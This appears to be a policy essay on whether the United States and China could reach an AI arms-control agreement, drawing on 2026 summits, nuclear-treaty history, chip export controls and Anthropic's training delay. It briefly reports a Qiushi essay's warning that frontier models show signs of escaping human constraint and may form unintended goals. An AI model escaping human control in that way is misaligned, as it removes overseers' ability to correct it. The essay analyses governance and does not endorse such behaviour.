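President Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the White House in September 2026 and set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical, but only the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Yet the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Though trivial, the disagreement is a reason to be careful with one government's account of what the other has accepted.

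The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". China's own short record of the meeting gives little more detail, as jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Euronews'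 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the two leaders still disagreed about international rules.

None of these commitments limits model capabilities or provides for inspections. Both armed forces probably meant to keep people in charge of major operations anyway, so the military pledge has little depth, in Downs and colleagues' sense. The incident channel could be useful, but Beijing declined a Pentagon call on an existing crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon dispute (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

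Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by 青原 (Qing Yuan) on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's website, 求是网, repeated the warning on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors evidently stood by it.

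But 青原 does not propose slowing AI down. The essay argues that no mature model of governance exists to copy and that each country should choose its own rules. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, until the powers trust each other more. It blames the lack of trust partly on repeated unilateral export controls by "certain countries". The US Commerce Department tightened its controls on chips for China again on the day the essay appeared online. Some readers also take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

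*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, contrasts the Baruch Plan of 1946 with the NPT. The Baruch Plan would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. The NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what would make AI competition stable.

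On present evidence, the United States and China are unlikely to agree to mutual limits on AI. Both governments now describe dangers they might share, but the United States sees its lead in AI as protection, and China expects limits to preserve that lead. A serious accident could change these positions faster than any negotiation.

The United States and China could probably agree on limiting others. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the NPT in 1968, four years before they first capped their own missiles. Washington and Beijing also both complain about AI-assisted cyberattacks, although Bessent blames Chinese models and the *Qiushi* essay blames criminals. But Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which anyone can download, so China would have to restrain these companies to keep dangerous capabilities from other states. China also objects to small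 groups of countries making rules outside the United Nations, and a pact between two powers to restrict everyone else would look very much like that.

### Would China sign and cheat?

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China would support an AI treaty for two reasons. First, China expects American companies to obey the rules, because courts would enforce them, while the Communist Party could make sure Chinese companies did not. Second, China is behind in both leading models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up. Dodge and Hochberg compare the violations they expect from China with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They want the United States to develop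 AI as fast as possible and deny China the means to follow.

A company that broke a treaty would have more to fear from lawsuits, journalists and its own staff in the United States than in China. Whistleblowers are one of the few checks that would be ready soon, and they would probably work less well in China. But American law does not oblige the government to stay in an agreement. The United States left the JCPOA while Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits, so China also has reason to doubt that Washington would keep a bargain.

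The historical examples are weaker evidence against an agreement than they seem. By Dodge and Hochberg's own account, other governments knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond, so the failure was in enforcement rather than detection. Moscow hid the 9M729 missile, but it made its START I cuts and kept to New START for years while inspectors could visit. Such selective cheating is a good reason to require inspections rather than refuse every agreement.

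The second reason conflicts with how China behaves. If Beijing thought a slowdown would help it catch up, it should be campaigning for one. Thorbecke reports that Beijing instead sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can feel the risks that American companies describe. This makes a Chinese plot to obtain a treaty less likely, though it does not show that China would comply with one.

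Dodge and Hochberg also say that computing power, models and talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet they propose strict controls on these same inputs. Export controls are hard to enforce for much the same reasons as treaty limits, since officials have to know where the chips went. They report that Singapore charged three men in 2025 for allegedly hiding the real destination of servers, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations sought to use restricted chips through cloud services. If such leaks make a treaty hopeless, they also weaken the case for export controls. A treaty would at least let inspectors into Chinese data centres, which export controls do not.

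### Chip supply as leverage

American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States can therefore put a great deal of pressure on countries that want large data centres and cannot make their own chips, but it needs its allies' help to do so. These countries' dependence resembles the dependence that Miller thinks stopped American allies from starting nuclear programmes.

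The leverage over China is smaller and shrinking. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, was still the best that China could buy with a licence. Chinese companies had ordered few, because China was trying to build up its own supply. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind", but as a defender of the controls he had reason to say so.

Suppose a Chinese chip does a quarter of the work of an imported one at the same price. Losing imports then makes computing four times as expensive for China. If the Chinese chip improves to 80 percent of the imported one's output, losing imports adds only 25 percent to the cost. If China also exports its chips, the threat of a cutoff weakens against other states too, because they could replace American chips with Chinese ones. Export controls speed up these changes by guaranteeing Chinese manufacturers a home market.

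Dodge and Hochberg put the "half-life" of the Western advantage at five to ten years. They base this rough estimate on works from 2022 to 2024 and disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote that part of the article. If the half-life is five years, more than half of the advantage would be gone in five and a half years, the shortest time in which the chip meters that a treaty might rely on could become widespread. Governments that want to use chip supply to obtain an agreement would have to do so well before the best inspection tools are ready.

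The controls on China are also weak leverage because they are already in force. If China expects to be denied the best chips whatever it does, it has no more reason to comply than Iraq had when sanctions continued after its weapons were gone. The controls may still slow China down, but they would be useful in a negotiation only if Washington were willing to relax them.

Between the two great powers, the more dependable pressure is the prospect that if one cheats, the other will resume the race. Either could do so without a vote or help from allies. This prospect would deter cheating only if each government feared an unrestrained race more than it hoped to win one.

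### Trading chips and benefits for compliance

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe has proposed "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes as three commitments. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of AI widely, and jointly restrict chips and other essential inputs to states that stayed out. O'Keefe modelled the proposal on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered other countries nuclear technology for peaceful use.

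Dodge and Hochberg take Atoms for Peace as a warning, because some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. Supplying chips carries a similar risk, but a supplier can keep more control over computing than it could over nuclear training. It can rent out chips in its own data centres, see roughly how much each customer uses, and end the service. If it sells the chips instead, the buyer keeps them even if the supplier later changes its mind.

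Rented access to chips is as easy to withdraw as a sanctions waiver, so customers will value it less. A government that has watched the United States reimpose sanctions on Iran may prefer worse chips it owns. Long contracts and multiple suppliers could solve part of this problem, but each additional supplier has to agree on when to cut a customer off.

Demand for such an offer is strong. 青原 cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of venture investment in AI, and calls for computing support and training for poorer countries. In 2026 China set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, through which it could make its own offers. Coe's argument about rewards implies that few governments will accept inspections in return for chips from Washington if Beijing offers chips without inspections. An AI agreement can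 therefore include inducements for other states, but mainly if the two great powers first agree on the terms.

The obvious reward for China itself would be an easing of export controls, but this is unlikely at present because American policy is moving the other way. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the summit left the argument over chips unresolved. Washington would also be supplying the chips that would make cheating worthwhile, so it would probably insist on counting them after delivery. Chips sold under an agreement could go straight into a registry, making them easier to trace than smuggled ones.

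### What would protect a state that slowed down

A state that slows its AI development has reason to fear that a rival will secretly continue and overtake it, and that stronger states will coerce it anyway.

The first fear depends on how far ahead a state is and how quickly it would find out. Suppose, for illustration, that one country leads another by six months of normal progress and both stop. The second country secretly continues at a fraction *f* of its normal pace, the first discovers this after *D* months, and it then needs *R* months to restart, during which the cheat works openly at full speed. The lead shrinks by:

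fD + R months

| Secret effort | Pace (f) | Months until discovery (D) | Months to restart (R) | Lead lost | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, found early | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Small, found late | 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Large, found late | 0.5 | 12 | 1 | 7 | None: the cheat is a month ahead |

The leader can therefore tolerate inspectors who are generally slow, as long as they would catch a large effort quickly. It can also protect itself by keeping its chips and staff ready, much as Iran kept its centrifuges in storage. The model assumes steady progress. If AI begins to do most AI research, a few months could matter much more, and staying ready would protect the leader less.

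The trailing country has no such margin. If the leader cheats in the same ways, a gap of six months grows to nine or thirteen months. Even if nobody cheats, a freeze keeps the trailing country behind while it lasts, which was the Soviet complaint about the Baruch Plan. START I avoided this by giving both sides the same ceiling. An equal ceiling on AI would let China catch up, but Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Either a freeze or an equal ceiling would make one of the two countries give up what it most wants to keep. The superpowers faced a milder version of this problem because their arsenals were roughly equal by the time they agreed.

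Some strategists would rely on threats instead. Hatz summarises a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power would deter the other from trying to dominate alone by being able to sabotage its AI infrastructure. This might discourage an open race, but it could also weaken the inspections that an agreement needs. The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites left inspectors unable to say where its uranium was, and a government that expected sabotage would have good reason to hide its data centres.

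Coercion over other disputes would be harder to rule out. Washington and Beijing also disagree about tariffs, Taiwan and other issues, and the United States could use chip controls as leverage in any of these disputes. Pauly found the same difficulty in his nuclear cases. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts already see the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal as tests of the two countries' truce. Washington could try to keep these disputes separate from the AI agreement by promising that certain chips will stay available as long as the AI limits hold, regardless of trade disputes, but a future president could break that promise.

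An AI agreement could assure at least the leading state that it won't be overtaken. It is unlikely to include a believable promise not to use the chip supply for other ends. Smaller states' prospects depend on whether the great powers vouch for the deal together. Assad gave up his declared chemicals while Russia was protecting him, but few governments would want to depend on such protection for long.

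### Who wants to slow down

De Klerk thought South Africa's nuclear bombs had become a burden. No leading government thinks this about AI, which could bring economic growth as well as military power. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September, notes that AI shows a "self-accelerating trend", and Xi says that AI must stay under human control. A government could hold both views and still build AI faster. For now, governments are unlikely to be already willing to limit AI, except in narrow ways that require them to give up little.

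On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Senior people at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

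The delay is some evidence of willingness because it required a sacrifice, which Anthropic made soon after becoming answerable to public shareholders. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates its stock market listing to 19 November, eleven days before the announcement. But the sacrifice was probably small. Anthropic had released a leading model three weeks earlier, and smaller experiments continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

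A company that paused for longer would lose customers to competitors, so even one that wants to slow down has reason to wait until others must do so too. In China, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. Companies are therefore partly willing to slow down, but this depends on what their rivals do, so their willingness is more useful for starting a treaty than for replacing one. Their requests for common rules give governments political cover, and their data could show whether a slowdown is feasible.

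### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Critics of the comparison, as Hatz summarises them, argue that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology, and that software is harder to detect than a reactor. They also note that private companies do most of the work on AI, that experts disagree about the danger, and that the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as something governments can count and cap, because countries compete over whole industries rather than a stock of arms.

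Some of these differences are matters of degree. Enriched uranium also fuels power stations, and the OPCW routinely inspects private chemical plants. Chips are far easier to detect than software. The general-purpose objection is more serious, because a strict AI limit could deprive a country of much more civilian benefit than a limit on missiles did. That would raise V in the compliance inequality for nearly every government, so an agreement would need stronger penalties and rewards, or a narrower limit.

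Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts for describing rivalry, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not show that a nuclear policy would work for AI. Her review covers only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so it probably includes few scholars who think it offers none.

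Disagreement about the danger of AI may be the hardest difference to overcome. The risk of losing control of AI is still partly a forecast, whereas after Hiroshima no government doubted what the bomb could do. Even so, 43 years passed between the first atomic bombs and the first American inspections of Soviet missile bases.
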